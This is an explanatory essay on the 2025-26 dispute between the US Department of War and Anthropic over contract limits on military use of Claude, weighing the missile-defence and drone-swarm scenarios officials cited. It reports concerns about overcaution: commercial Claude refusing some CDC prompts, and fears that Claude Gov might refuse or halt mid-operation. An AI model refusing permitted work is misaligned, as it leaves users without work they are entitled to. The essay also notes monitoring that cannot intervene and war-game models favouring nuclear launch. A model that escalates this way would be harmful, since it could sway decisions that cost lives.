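# Disputed operational scenarios as arguments for removing limits on military AI

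## What a use-case claim is and how the dispute over Claude began

A use-case claim is a statement that a particular operation needs a technology and that restricting it would prevent or endanger the operation. Governments make such claims when they want someone to lift a limit. American officials made them about encryption exports, locked iPhones and the bulk collection of phone records. In 2025 and 2026 the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025 (hereafter "the Department"), made them about Claude. Claude is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that answers questions, writes code and can carry out tasks with little supervision. Its maker, Anthropic, forbade certain military uses. Officials replied that the company's limits could interfere with, among other things, the response to a nuclear missile.

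A claim of this kind packs several factual assertions into one story, and because the danger in the story is usually real, a listener can easily grant the rest along with it. Four questions separate the assertions:

1. Could the scenario happen?
2. Would the technology do necessary work in it?
3. Would the restriction block that work?
4. Would anything short of removing the restriction solve the problem?

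The claim supports removing the restriction only if the answers run yes, yes, yes and no.

In a hypothetical case, a coast guard leases a translation model under a contract that forbids using it to decide asylum applications. An official wants to remove the clause because of what could happen if a boat capsized at night. The survivors might speak a language nobody on the cutter knows, and the crew would need to find out how many people were still in the water. This emergency is realistic, and if the crew could not reach an interpreter by radio, only the model could translate. But it is not a reason to remove the clause, because asking how many passengers a boat carried does not decide anyone's asylum application. If a cautious captain might read the clause more broadly, one added sentence about rescues would remove the doubt.

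Whether the contract forbids the rescue depends heavily on its wording. If it had forbidden any use of the model "on migrants", it would have covered the rescue. The question would then be whether an exception, meaning an agreed permission for a defined use that the contract otherwise forbids, could achieve what the official wanted to achieve by removing the limit entirely.

### Contract terms, trained refusals and monitoring software

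Whether a restriction blocks an operation also depends on the kind of restriction. The provider, the company that makes and supplies the model, can write a usage policy into the contract, listing purposes for which the customer agrees not to use the model. A customer who breaks the policy still gets an answer from the model, and the provider may complain or end the contract afterwards. A trained refusal is a model's learned tendency to decline certain requests, and it takes effect immediately, whatever the contract allows. Monitoring software runs alongside the model and scores users' requests, and some versions can also stop an exchange.

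The commercial version of Claude has all of these, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August in one of the two lawsuits that grew out of the dispute. In Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, monitoring software records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see them and the software cannot intervene. Claude Gov is also trained differently. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) advertised models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information" than the commercial model, but it gave no refusal rate, so some trained refusals may well remain.

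In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the commercial Claude model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The Department's lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly, though it involved neither Claude Gov nor the Department.

The court found that the usage policy covering the Department's work was "a purely contractual limit", that Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means, and that the company could not directly see how the Department used the model. The evidence came from Anthropic, an interested party. But the Department, which runs or contracts for the systems in question, did not contradict this account, though it had strong reason to. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026),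 the appeals court opinion in the other lawsuit, likewise describes the dispute as one over "contractual prohibitions".

If an officer had asked Claude Gov for something the usage policy forbade, the policy would not have stopped the model from answering. Only a trained refusal could have done that, and deleting the policy from the contract would not by itself have changed the model's training. Officials sometimes conflated the policy with the training. A senior administration official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* objected both to negotiating individual uses with the company, which is a contract issue, and to the chance that Claude might "unexpectedly block certain applications", which is an issue with the model's behaviour.

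A contract term can still hinder an operation by limiting preparation for it. Armed forces plan around a tool, connect it to other systems and rehearse with it long before an emergency. A department that keeps its agreements will not build a system around a use it has promised to avoid, so the capability may not exist when an emergency comes. A use-case claim about a usage policy is therefore more plausible when it concerns preparation than when it describes a tool that stops working in the middle of an emergency.

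### From the first deployments to the designations

Claude reached American defence and intelligence agencies in November 2024 through Palantir, a data analytics company whose hosting platform already met some of the government's strictest security requirements. The Department began using Claude Gov through partner companies in March 2025. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. The district court found that, as of January 2026, it permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those prohibitions were in force, the Department's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance.

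In July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic's agreement ran for two years.

The dispute began that autumn, in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the Department's three million military and civilian staff access to AI models. The Department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", a contract term under which the law, rather than the provider's policy, limits use. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) dates the demand to September 2025 and calls it a reversal because the Department had not previously objected to the restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the talks then widened from one platform to every present and future deployment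 of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses about these bans with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

While those two were still negotiating, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the demand into policy for every supplier. His memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave procurement officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Hegseth justified this by describing military AI as a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment"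 (alignment is the work of making a model reliably follow human intentions). He wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release. The memorandum has a classified annex, but its public text names no operation that a usage policy had obstructed, so the public text makes no use-case claim.

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive who was present, whose account the Department did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until late afternoon on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the Department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on security grounds. Alternatively, he might invoke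 the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defence. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

The Department sent new contract language during the week. Anthropic said the language had "made virtually no progress" on either limit, according to ClickOrlando's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* (2026), and on 26 February Amodei publicly refused the demand. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

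The formal papers were dated 3 March and reached Anthropic on 4 March. They contained two designations, each under a different statute. One, under a law specific to the Department, bars a supplier from procurements for national security systems. The other, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, could lead to exclusion across the whole government, Anthropic argued. Earlier on 4 March, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

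### What each side was defending

Michael rested the Department's case on democratic authority. Congress passes laws, the president signs them, agencies write the regulations, and the military complies. In his view, a company that adds its own rules is making policy on war and surveillance without having been elected. "That is not democratic," he told reporters in February, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*. He pointed to existing surveillance law and the Department's long-standing regulations on autonomy. He still wanted guardrails, but ones "tuned for military applications".

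Officials supported the constitutional argument with two practical ones. The official who spoke to Axios said that there was considerable grey area around both of Anthropic's categories, and that it was unworkable for the Department to negotiate individual cases. According to CBS News' *What's behind the Anthropic-Pentagon feud*, Michael told an event that month that he worried forces would come to depend on a model and then be unable to use it in an urgent situation. Another defence official told CBS that legality is the Pentagon's responsibility as the end user. If the Department is held responsible for an unlawful strike, it can fairly argue that it should decide which lawful strikes to carry out.

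Anthropic's two limits rest on different grounds. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defended the limit on weapons on engineering grounds. Once activated, a fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention, and in his view today's models are too unreliable to power one. He acknowledged that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital, and said the Department had not accepted an offer of joint research on reliability. This objection relies on the company's claim to know, as the manufacturer, how its product fails, and it could lapse as models improve.

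Amodei's objection to mass surveillance was about law, so better engineering would not answer it. American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model can automatically assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, for a whole population. Amodei wrote that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. Michael's argument is stronger here than on weapons, since Anthropic has no special expertise in what surveillance law ought to permit. Anthropic answered that a supplier may decline to sell a service, and that the Department was free to buy elsewhere. Amodei promised to help with the handover if it did.

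On the day of the refusal, the Department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote in a post quoted by Common Dreams that the Department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted only permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", so that Anthropic could not jeopardise critical operations. The two sides' positions on weapons do look close, and they disagreed largely over who would define human involvement in a borderline case. They were further apart on surveillance than Parnell suggested. He treated mass surveillance as already illegal, but Amodei's example was a legal practice, and a contract for all lawful uses would have let the Department use Claude to analyse purchased records.

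Switching suppliers was also harder than either side made it sound. In February 2026 Claude was the only leading AI model on the Department's classified networks, and the same official who threatened to cut Anthropic off conceded to Axios that its competitors "are just behind" in specialised government applications. This supports Michael's fear of dependence and weakens Anthropic's reply that a dissatisfied customer could leave.

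Amodei also wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two limits had not been a barrier to the military's adoption and use of its models. That knowledge was limited, because Anthropic could not see what the Department did with Claude, and officers who dropped a plan after reading the usage policy would have had no reason to tell the company. The Department was in a far better position to know of an operation that the limits had stopped.

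## The missile attack scenario

The dispute's best-known claim about a specific use of Claude began as a hypothetical question. In December 2025 Michael asked Anthropic's leaders what they would do if missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help to shoot them down. Department officials later said that Amodei's answer was to phone the company. Anthropic denied it, but Michael was still retelling the story in August 2026. The alleged answer would be absurd, since nobody can settle a contract question during a missile attack. But even if Amodei gave it, that would not show that Anthropic's limits endangered the country's defences. Whether they did depends on what the draft contracts allowed, how missile defence works and what Claude could do in it.

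### Rival accounts of the December meeting

The story first appeared on 24 February 2026, hours after Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, reported that Michael asked whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons meant it would refuse to help against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during an attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence. A company spokesman called the accusation "patently false" and said "every iteration of our proposed contract language" would let its models support missile defence and similar uses.

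A few days later, the hypothetical threat had become nuclear. A defence official described a question about an intercontinental ballistic missile in *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, and summed up Amodei's reply as "You could call us and we'd work it out". This is the official's characterisation, not a quotation from Amodei.

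Michael later told the story under his own name. He told it to the online magazine Pirate Wires (2026) and on a podcast that aired the same week, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He also posted about it on X, in a message reproduced in the blog post *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, and described the meeting in a declaration for Anthropic's California lawsuit. In August, CDR Salamander (2026) transcribed another telling, from a later podcast, in the military affairs blog post *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*.

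| Where the account appeared | Who gave it | The threat | Anthropic's reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, February | People familiar with the administration | Hypersonic missiles heading for US soil | Check with Anthropic during the attack |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, February | A defence official | A nuclear ICBM | Call, "and we'd work it out" |
| Pirate Wires, March | Michael | A hypersonic barrage, with 90 seconds to act | "Maybe that's an exception", but call every time |
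| SecurityWeek, March | Michael | A Chinese hypersonic missile, with 90 seconds to act | "OK, we'll give you an exception for that" |
| *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, March | Michael, on X | A missile attack that would kill millions | Amodei "would consider an exception" |
| U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August | Michael, in his declaration of 24 March | None in the passage the court quoted | Call "in real time" to seek an exception to a red line |
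| CDR Salamander, August | Michael | A Chinese hypersonic missile, with two minutes to act | "Just give me a call. We'll work it out" |

Some of the differences between accounts are harmless. The declaration dates the meeting to 4 December 2025, which agrees with Semafor's "early December". The Post's "last month" would put it in January and is probably a mistake. Michael put the number of witnesses at 20 in early March, 15 on X and 20 again in August, but people who retell a story for months often vary such details.

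The differences in Anthropic's answer matter more, because they determine whether an officer would have to phone the company. A call would be needed if Anthropic had only promised to consider an exception when the time came, but not if it had agreed to one and written it into the contract. Michael has told the story both ways. On the podcast that SecurityWeek reported, he said Anthropic had granted the exception, and he complained that he could not foresee every other exception he might need.

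Michael's declaration deserves the most weight, because a witness who lies in one risks prosecution for perjury. It is also among the mildest accounts of the exchange. Michael attributed the remark to "Anthropic leadership" and described a call to seek an exception to one of the company's red lines. The passage that the court quoted mentions neither Amodei nor missiles. *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, whose author openly sides with the company, points out that the government's earlier brief had left out the missile conversation. The omission is odd, because the exchange was important to the Department's case. In the memorandum that justified the designation, Michael had accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and his declaration based that charge on what the company's leaders had said at the December meeting.

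Anthropic's evidence about the meeting is also incomplete. Sarah Heck, its head of policy, stated under oath that the company never wanted a role in approving operations. Michael replied that she was not in the room when the missile question came up. If he is right, she can speak to the company's position but not to what Amodei said that day. Amodei and Michael also each had an interest in the outcome. Amodei was defending his company, and The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) reports that Michael's financial disclosures showed he had held stock in its rival xAI. Testimony from some of the 15 or 20 other people present would be more useful than another account from either side.

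Anthropic's leaders may have agreed that missile defence should be allowed, and added that the Department could call them about other uses that came close to a red line. Michael may have heard the second remark as a condition on the first. This reconstruction is a guess, but it fits most of the accounts and would explain why he described a general procedure in his declaration but a call about a missile in his interviews.

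### The draft wording on missile defence

Anthropic's statement about "every iteration" is easier to check than anyone's memory of a meeting, because the two sides exchanged drafts by email. Some of those emails became public around the start of July 2026. In passages The Next Web quoted, Michael called Anthropic's guardrails "just not workable" and wrote that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons. He would have had little reason to deny the distinction unless Anthropic had proposed to treat defensive weapons differently, so the emails support the company's claim that it offered some kind of exception for defence.

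They do not confirm the spokesman's statement that every draft had a clause on missile defence, and The Next Web's quotations contain no such clause. The most important draft is the first one Anthropic sent after 4 December, because it would show whether the company had the exception in mind from the beginning or added it after Michael complained.

The evidence that the offer existed by the end of the talks is stronger, and some of it comes from the Department's side. Albergotti reported that Amodei told Hegseth on 24 February that Claude could be used to automate missile defence. Automation goes further than the "support" the spokesman mentioned, which might mean only summarising radar reports for a human crew. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had been amenable to using AI in Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield.

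Anthropic's statement also covers only the language it proposed, and the agreements already in force may have been stricter. In the podcast that CDR Salamander transcribed, Michael said that when he took over the Department's AI work he found 25 pages of restrictions, including one against using AI to defend against a missile attack. Stone, a reporter who covered a speech Michael gave in March, recorded a similar complaint that the terms had ruled out planning an operation that might lead to explosions. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, so Michael could be right about the old contracts and Anthropic right about its new drafts. The old restrictions would be a good reason to renegotiate, which the two sides were already doing.

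Heck also described draft language in which Anthropic disclaimed "any right to control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision-making". A company that meant to require a phone call before each interception is unlikely to have offered that language. The disclaimer alone would not have made a forbidden use permissible, so the exception for missile defence was still necessary.

### How much time a missile attack leaves

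An ICBM takes roughly half an hour to travel between continents. Its rockets burn for the first three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space for about 20 minutes and falls through the atmosphere in the last minute or so. Defenders have to detect the launch, track the missile, tell the warhead from any decoys, decide to fire and get an interceptor to the target.

The table gives rough times for the overlapping stages of that sequence, and then for the 90 seconds in Michael's hypersonic case. The division of the 90 seconds is only an illustration, and assumes that satellites have already spotted the missile and that the interceptor needs a minute to reach it.

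| Stage | ICBM | Michael's 90-second case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | About the first minute, when satellites see the rocket's heat | Complete before the 90 seconds begin |
| Tracking | Minutes 1 to 10, first by satellite and then by radar | 10 seconds |
| Telling the target from other objects | Minutes 5 to 20 | 10 seconds |
| Decision | A few minutes | 10 seconds |
| Intercept | 5 to 15 minutes of interceptor flight | 60 seconds |

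A phone call to a company in San Francisco would be reckless in the ICBM case and futile in the other, so that part of Michael's argument is right under any version of the story.

However, his figure of 90 seconds cannot refer to the length of a whole attack from China. At high altitude, five times the speed of sound is about 1.5 kilometres per second. A missile at that speed covers 135 kilometres in 90 seconds and would need almost two hours to cross 10,000 kilometres of ocean. Long-range hypersonic weapons fly much faster, but they would still take tens of minutes.

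The figure makes more sense as the time an interceptor in orbit would have to hit an ICBM while its engines are still burning. A solid-fuelled ICBM burns for about three minutes, and satellites need perhaps a minute of that to detect it and estimate its course, which might leave the interceptor 90 seconds or so. This matches Michael's description to Pirate Wires of a layer of Golden Dome that would shoot from space, where stationing human operators would be impractical. A ship or a base could also face a 90-second deadline if its radar first picked up a fast missile about 135 kilometres away.

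Michael said that AI might have to decide whether an object was a decoy, a missile's head or its body. If he meant a shot at a rising missile, he combined two problems that mostly arise at different times. While the engines are burning, the warhead and its decoys are normally still packed together, and the interceptor's main difficulty is finding the missile's body next to its much brighter exhaust. The decoys come out later and coast alongside the warhead, because there is no air to slow the lighter ones down. Telling them from the warhead is very hard, but the defenders have many minutes to try.

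An attack could certainly leave people too little time to direct each shot, but Golden Dome, the defence Michael had in mind, did not yet exist in December 2025. SecurityWeek called it a future programme, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that many experts considered a space-based shield fanciful, although AI was critical to the plan. Anthropic's usage policy therefore could not have stopped an officer from using Golden Dome in December 2025. It could only have affected how engineers designed the system.

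### What a language model could add to automated defences

Armed forces solved part of this problem decades ago without language models. Aegis, the US Navy's air and missile defence system, links a ship's radars to its interceptors. Its computers turn radar echoes into tracks, predict where each object is going, compare its speed and path with those of known threats, and calculate when to fire. The crew can approve each engagement or, when attacks come too fast for that, switch on a mode in which the system fires at anything that meets criteria they set in advance, unless somebody stops it. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system, can also engage ballistic missiles automatically while its crew supervises.

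In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had very little time to question the classification and fired, killing the jet's two airmen. The software was built for this one task and engineers had tested it for years, so the accident suggests that a general-purpose model given the same job should have to meet a high standard.

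A large language model would be poorly suited to the innermost part of such a system. A fire-control computer updates its tracks many times a second, while a language model generates text one word or fragment at a time. A hundred-word reply typically takes a few seconds, which is much of the ten seconds the table allows for a decision, and a model that reasons at length before replying can take minutes. The model could also give different answers to nearly identical inputs, which makes it hard to certify. Michael warned in his memorandum on Anthropic that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". He was arguing that the company could not be trusted, but that weakness would be just as worrying in a weapon that an enemy is trying to fool.

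Michael usually spoke of "AI" in these scenarios, which includes much more than Claude. A small neural network trained on infrared images might well help separate warheads from decoys within milliseconds. A defence contractor could build one without Anthropic, and Anthropic's usage policy would not apply to it. To show that the policy endangered missile defence, the Department would have to identify a task that required Claude or a similar model.

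Language models could help with missile defense, mostly in work done before or after an attack. Engineers could use Claude to write and check tracking software, invent difficult test cases, or search the data from a failed intercept for the cause. Planners could use it to compare radar sites. During an ICBM's half-hour flight, a model could combine reports from several commands and draft a summary within seconds. None of these uses involves a model choosing and attacking a target.

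The summary is the riskiest item on that list, because a president may have to decide within the same half hour whether to retaliate. A senior defence official told the Post that a human would remain in the loop on every decision to use nuclear weapons. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, thought this was an insufficient safeguard, because a model's advice could sway that person. The Post also reported that versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all quickly favoured launching warheads in a war game at King's College London.

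Michael's best answer is that he was planning for later systems. He told the podcast that autonomous warfare would "someday" be real and that he needed a partner who would work on it with him. Models have improved quickly, and one that is too slow or erratic to direct interceptors today might be good enough in five years. But that argument concerns research and future contracts. In the attack he asked about, Claude would probably have been useful in supporting the defence but not needed to shoot the missile down.

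### The Department's own rule on fast defences

The Department has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, when it issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It revised the directive in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so an Aegis ship in its automatic mode counts.

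The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can vary with the weapon and the situation. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. As under secretary for research and engineering, Michael is one of the three at the first stage.

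The main exemption from that review is for supervised weapons that protect a crewed base, ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided the weapons target objects and not people. A Patriot battery guarding an airfield clearly qualifies. Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors probably do not, because they would guard a whole continent and the exemption covers only local defence. They would therefore probably need the senior review or a waiver, which the deputy secretary can grant for an urgent military need.

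Michael said in March 2026 that the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, and he described shooting at missiles in space as low-risk. SecurityWeek's report does not make clear whether these procedures would amend the directive or only supplement it. The directive's 2023 version was in force when he questioned Amodei.

His view of the risk is mostly sound. An interceptor that misses in space is unlikely to hit a bystander. A mistaken shot at a rising rocket would be more serious, since the rocket might be carrying another country's satellite or a crew, and a space launch can be hard to tell from a missile in the first minute or two.

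The directive also undercuts the idea that a commander cannot work under a general rule with exceptions, because the Department wrote such a rule for itself and made fast missile defence one of the exceptions. The comparison is imperfect because the Department can waive or rewrite its own directive at will, but would need Anthropic's consent to change a contract.

### Whether Anthropic's limits would have blocked the defence

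If Anthropic had offered no exception, its limit on weapons would have covered part of the scenario. The limit applied to weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, as an automated interceptor does. Anthropic could have argued that the ban concerned lethal autonomous warfare and that destroying an unmanned missile kills nobody, but the Department could reasonably have objected to relying on that reading for missile defence. The limit would have mattered much less if Claude helped people track the missile and a person gave the order to fire.

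Even where the limit applied, it was only a contract term, so it could not have stopped anything during the attack. The supposed phone call would also have been only a promise, and the interceptor would still have fired if a commander had skipped the call. The harm would more plausibly have come much earlier, if the Department's lawyers had told the engineers not to build Claude into the interceptor's controls.

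According to Stone, Michael warned that Claude might in theory "just stop in the middle of an operation" because somebody using it had broken the contract. A breach could not itself make Claude stop, but training it to refuse certain requests could. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that Anthropic had built its two limits into its models' safeguards as well as its contracts. If Claude Gov had been trained to refuse requests about autonomous weapons, it might have refused to control an interceptor.

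If Claude might refuse to help during a missile attack, that would be a reason to test it, which the Department already does. The district court found that the Department and its cloud suppliers evaluate each new Claude model before it enters service, using prompts that imitate real tasks, and that Anthropic does not run or supervise the evaluation. A simulated missile attack would probably reveal a tendency to refuse, although no set of tests can cover every phrasing of a request. The Department could then ask for a retrained model or not use Claude for that task.

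### Agreeing on the exception beforehand

Both sides describe Anthropic as willing to allow missile defence, so the obvious solution was to write that permission into the contract. A clause might have let the Department use Claude to detect, track and intercept missiles in flight towards the United States, its forces or its allies, with or without human approval of each shot, and without notifying Anthropic. An officer in Michael's 90-second scenario would then not have needed to call Anthropic for permission.

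The Department did not accept that this would be enough. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," an official told Albergotti. On this view, a commander must not have to wonder whether a call is needed, even if the answer is no. Wondering wastes seconds, and a crew that has practised hesitating may hesitate in a real attack. This objection is fair if the exception is vague or depends on permission at the time. It is much weaker against a clause like the one above, because lawyers would apply the clause when the Department approved the system, long before any crew switched it on. Crews follow their rules of engagement, and very few would ever read the supplier's contract.

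Michael's remark that the Department sees no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons raises a harder problem, which is that the same equipment often does both jobs. In 2008 a US Navy cruiser used an Aegis interceptor, designed to stop ballistic missiles, to destroy a failing American satellite. An exception for "defensive weapons" would invite arguments about whether such an interceptor qualifies, which could largely be avoided by limiting the exception to one kind of target, missiles already in flight.

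A contract exception for missile defence would still leave room for dispute over what it covers. Armed forces also defend against missiles by destroying launchers before they fire, which can kill the launchers' crews. Michael might call an autonomous strike on a launcher missile defence, while Anthropic might call it the kind of lethal autonomous attack that it considered Claude too unreliable to carry out. A contract could settle that case too, but only if the negotiators anticipated it, and Michael's main complaint was that he could not be expected to anticipate every case.

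## Drone swarms and the argument that exceptions cannot work

Michael paired the missile attack with a second emergency and drew a broader conclusion from it. In the version he gave Pirate Wires in March 2026, hundreds of drones descend on a military base while everyone there is asleep. People could not react fast enough, but an AI defence system could shoot the drones down with a laser. He said Anthropic's team answered "Oh, interesting" and granted an exception. In the August podcast that CDR Salamander transcribed, he said the base had a thousand sleeping soldiers, the drones included decoys, and Anthropic answered "I think we could work on that".

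The two versions differ on whether Anthropic granted an exception or only promised to work on one, but it did not refuse in either. The swarm scenario is therefore not evidence that the company's limits would have left a base undefended. Michael objected that he would have to keep imagining emergencies and requesting an exception for each. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," he recalled telling Anthropic, and he could not predict the future either. So he wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses.

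The attack itself is realistic. In January 2024 a single drone killed three American soldiers in their living quarters at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than a hundred small drones into Russia and launched them at several air bases on the same day.

A base would need automation to defend itself against a large drone swarm. A laser has to stay on a drone for several seconds to burn through it. Suppose 300 drones approach at 100 kilometres an hour and the laser has a range of five kilometres. The first drones would reach the base three minutes after coming into range. If the laser needs four seconds for each drone, including the time to swing to the next, it would destroy about 45 in those three minutes. The base would need more lasers, or guns and jammers as well, and software to assign each drone to a weapon faster than a crew could.

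That software would probably not be Claude, so Anthropic's usage policy would not cover it. Mike Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the Department's directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, discussed the dispute on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. He agreed with Anthropic that nobody should put a model trained on the internet into a weapon and hope it hits the right target. He said engineers would use a specialised algorithm trained on specialised data, which probably would not be a language model.

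### From unpredictable uses to all lawful uses

Michael's argument does not depend on the details of the swarm, however. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can foresee every situation in which the armed forces will need AI.
2. A contract can contain only a limited number of exceptions.
3. Sooner or later, an emergency will call for a use that the contract forbids and no exception covers.
4. Stopping to ask the provider for permission could then cost lives.
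5. Only a contract for all lawful uses prevents this.

Military needs are unpredictable, but an unforeseen use requires an exception only if the contract forbids it. How often the military needs exceptions therefore depends on how much the contract forbids. Michael's argument is strong against the 25 pages of terms he inherited, because a military that isn't allowed to use Claude even to plan a strike would constantly be asking for exceptions.

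The argument is much weaker against the two limits that Anthropic kept. A new use would need an exception only if it amounted to lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and most of what three million people do with a language model is far from either. Emmy Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gave ChinaTalk a typical example, in which a model rewrites a classified report so that an ally can read it without learning too much. The contract would permit that use even if nobody had foreseen it.

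The negotiators also did not have to look far ahead, because Anthropic's 2025 agreement ran for two years and the parties could have revised the exceptions whenever they renewed it. Michael could fairly answer that weapons stay in service for decades, and that no engineer wants a component whose permitted uses may change at the next renewal. But the component would change anyway, because Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and must train a complete replacement, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found. Each replacement would be a natural time to reconsider the exceptions.

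CDR Salamander supported Michael, drawing on its author's experience at the headquarters of the NATO-led force in Kabul. He had to plan around "national caveats", restrictions that governments placed on their own troops in Afghanistan. As he describes it, a district might have 2,500 soldiers, of whom only 100 could go on combat missions. Similarly, if a system combines models from four providers, each with its own policy, its planners have to work within all four policies, a difficulty that is easy to miss when looking at one company. However, NATO's planners knew the caveats in advance, and the coalition took the troops because it preferred restricted help to none.

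### Exceptions for whole classes of use

Although a contract can contain only so many exceptions, a single exception can cover any number of situations. Suppose a clause let the Department use Claude to detect, track and destroy unmanned objects attacking a place, ship or vehicle with people in it. Michael could have got this clause without describing the sleeping soldiers, and it would cover the drones in his scenario as well as mortar shells, explosive boats and weapons that nobody has invented yet.

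The Department's directive already exempts local defences against fast attacks as a class, and the new procedures that SecurityWeek reported would sort weapons by risk. If officials can define classes for their own rules, they can describe some of the same classes in a contract.

Such an exception would probably not have been controversial. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten that sharply criticises the Department's demand, accepts that some fully autonomous weapons, such as naval missile defences, are clearly appropriate today.

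Writing the ban itself is harder. Probasco challenged anyone who puts "autonomous weapons" in a contract to define the term. Horowitz thought nobody should use Anthropic's phrase "fully autonomous weapon system", and pointed out that the Pentagon has, by its own definition, deployed autonomous weapons for about 40 years. A carelessly worded ban could therefore forbid Claude's use in equipment that has protected ships since the 1980s. Michael's objection that the same weapon can defend or attack also applies to an exception for drone defence, but as with missiles, the clause can name the target instead of the weapon.

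Some cases would still fall between classes. If a helicopter with a crew flew in among the attacking drones, the clause above would require a human decision before the system could fire at it, and people on the base might die during the wait. Michael is right that no set of exceptions will be complete, but a handful of classes would leave far fewer gaps than a list of scenarios. The remaining gaps would tend to be cases like the helicopter, where a pause for human judgment is most justified.

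An exception for defending bases would also not have given Michael everything he wanted. According to an Associated Press report in The Republic, he saw Anthropic's restrictions as an obstacle while the military, in competition with China, was trying to give more autonomy to swarms of armed drones, underwater vehicles and other machines. Because those swarms would attack, someone can agree that a laser should protect sleeping soldiers without agreeing to the swarms. The case for them needs its own evidence about what the machines would attack and how often they would be wrong.

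### What Amodei proposed in the emails

Emails between the two men show that they disagreed widely about the form of an agreement. In January 2026, after several weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV" (Dellinger, 2026, *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic*). Amodei restated the two limits, and in an email of 15 January he explained his proposed guardrails in detail. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations.

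The district court's account of the emails and of Anthropic's sworn evidence includes a technical reason for the limit on surveillance, in addition to Amodei's point that the law had fallen behind AI. Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Even a user who was careful to stay within the law could break it that way, so this should have concerned the Department too.

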